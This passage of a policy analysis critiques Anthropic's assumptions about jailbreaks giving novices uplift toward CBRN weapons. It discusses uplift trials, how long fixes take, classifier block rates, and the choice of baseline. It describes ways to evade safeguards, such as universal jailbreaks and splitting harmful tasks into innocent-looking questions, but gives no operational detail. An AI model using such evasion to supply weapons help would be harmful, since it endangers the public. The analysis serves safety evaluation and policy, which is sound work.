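Anthropic's own trial gives a reason to doubt its assumption that a novice needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. Participants with a helpful-only model wrote significantly better plans than the internet group after at most 16 hours of work over two days.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), another study of work done at a computer, found a larger effect. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, on problems that took up to 13 hours. So a beginner can get a good deal of help with planning and analysis in a day or two.

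The laboratory trial suggests that this help may not be enough. Hong and colleagues report that participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 over the average attendance of 37 sessions. That is far more than the dozens Anthropic had in mind. Yet they were no more likely than participants without models to finish the central tasks, and those who used the models most did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If hundreds of answers don't reliably get a beginner through the practical work, a plan written in two days probably won't either.

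That suggests the project is long and difficult, but not that the attacker needs the model throughout. Someone with some practical skill may mostly lack a plan, and could get one before Anthropic closes the jailbreak, since even its quicker fixes can take up to ten days. The assumption therefore looks safer for complete beginners than for people with some laboratory experience. The CBRN-3 threshold covers both groups, because an undergraduate science degree often includes laboratory work.

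Researchers could test the assumption by adding a third group to a trial like Hong's, with access to a model for the first two days and only the internet after that. If this group got as far as the people who kept the model for eight weeks, Anthropic would have no good reason to leave short sessions out of its main analysis. Because so few people finish all the steps, the researchers would do better to compare how many steps each group completed than how many people reached the end.

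An attacker might also get help without a jailbreak. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that an attacker could still get real help from a stronger model by splitting harmful tasks into innocent-looking questions. The time it takes to find a universal jailbreak doesn't measure this risk.

Before the release, the classifiers Anthropic relied on blocked everything from an earlier internal trial about planning an attack, but only 64.6 per cent of one public set of biology questions and 72.3 per cent of another. Anthropic didn't want them to block everything in those sets, which leave out the most dangerous material, because honest biologists need answers to many such questions. In Zhang's study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with both harmless and harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. This doesn't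 show that someone could combine innocent answers to make a weapon, but a company that says they couldn't should ask testers to try.

### The choice of baseline

All of these results measure the model against a baseline, and Anthropic's documents use three different ones. One is the tools available in 2023, which arguably include the weaker chatbots of that year.

In this invented example, experts grade novices' plans out of 100, and the safeguards fail the test if a jailbreak adds more than 20 points. Novices who use the jailbreak score 60.

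| Baseline | Score without the jailbreak | Gain from the jailbreak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks (version 1.0) | 20 | 40 | Fails |
| The tools of 2023 (2025 report) | 25 | 35 | Fails |
| Other available tools, including a rival's chatbot (version 2.2) | 55 | 5 | Passes |

The jailbreak and its answers are the same in every row. If the rival improved its safeguards and the best other tool then gave novices only 30 points, the gain would rise to 30 and Anthropic would fail without having changed anything. It is also unclear whether a tool is "available" if the attacker has to jailbreak it first, though jailbreaking the weakest of the leading models may cost less than $140.

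It is reasonable to count rivals' models in the comparison. If a novice can get equally good help elsewhere, restricting Anthropic's model prevents few attacks and makes the model less useful to honest biologists. This is the right comparison for estimating how much one release adds to the risk.

Comparing a jailbroken model with rivals' models is a bad way to decide whether safeguards are robust, because every company can do it at once. If two companies each sell a model that lets novices score 60 points when jailbroken, each can point to the other and report a gain of zero. Both pass, although novices can now score 35 points more than they could in 2023. Anthropic ruled out this argument in version 1.0 by leaving rivals' language models out of its baseline.

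Version 2.2 also gives a reason to exclude rivals' dangerous models from "other available tools". It lets Anthropic lower its safeguards because of a rival's conduct, but Anthropic must then acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case to the American government for regulation. If rivals' models counted as available tools, Anthropic could often get the same relief through the red-teaming criterion without either duty. But the ordinary meaning of "other available tools" includes a rival's chatbot, and Anthropic dropped the 2023 exclusion when it wrote that phrase.

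The tools of 2023 are the better baseline for deciding whether a system passes. Anthropic used them to define the CBRN-3 threshold, so that it could see how much risk the current generation of models was creating, and it would be odd to measure danger and protection from different baselines. Both trials come close to this baseline because their control groups had the internet but no chatbot. To also measure what a jailbreak adds to today's tools, researchers would need another group with the best rival model that a novice could realistically use.
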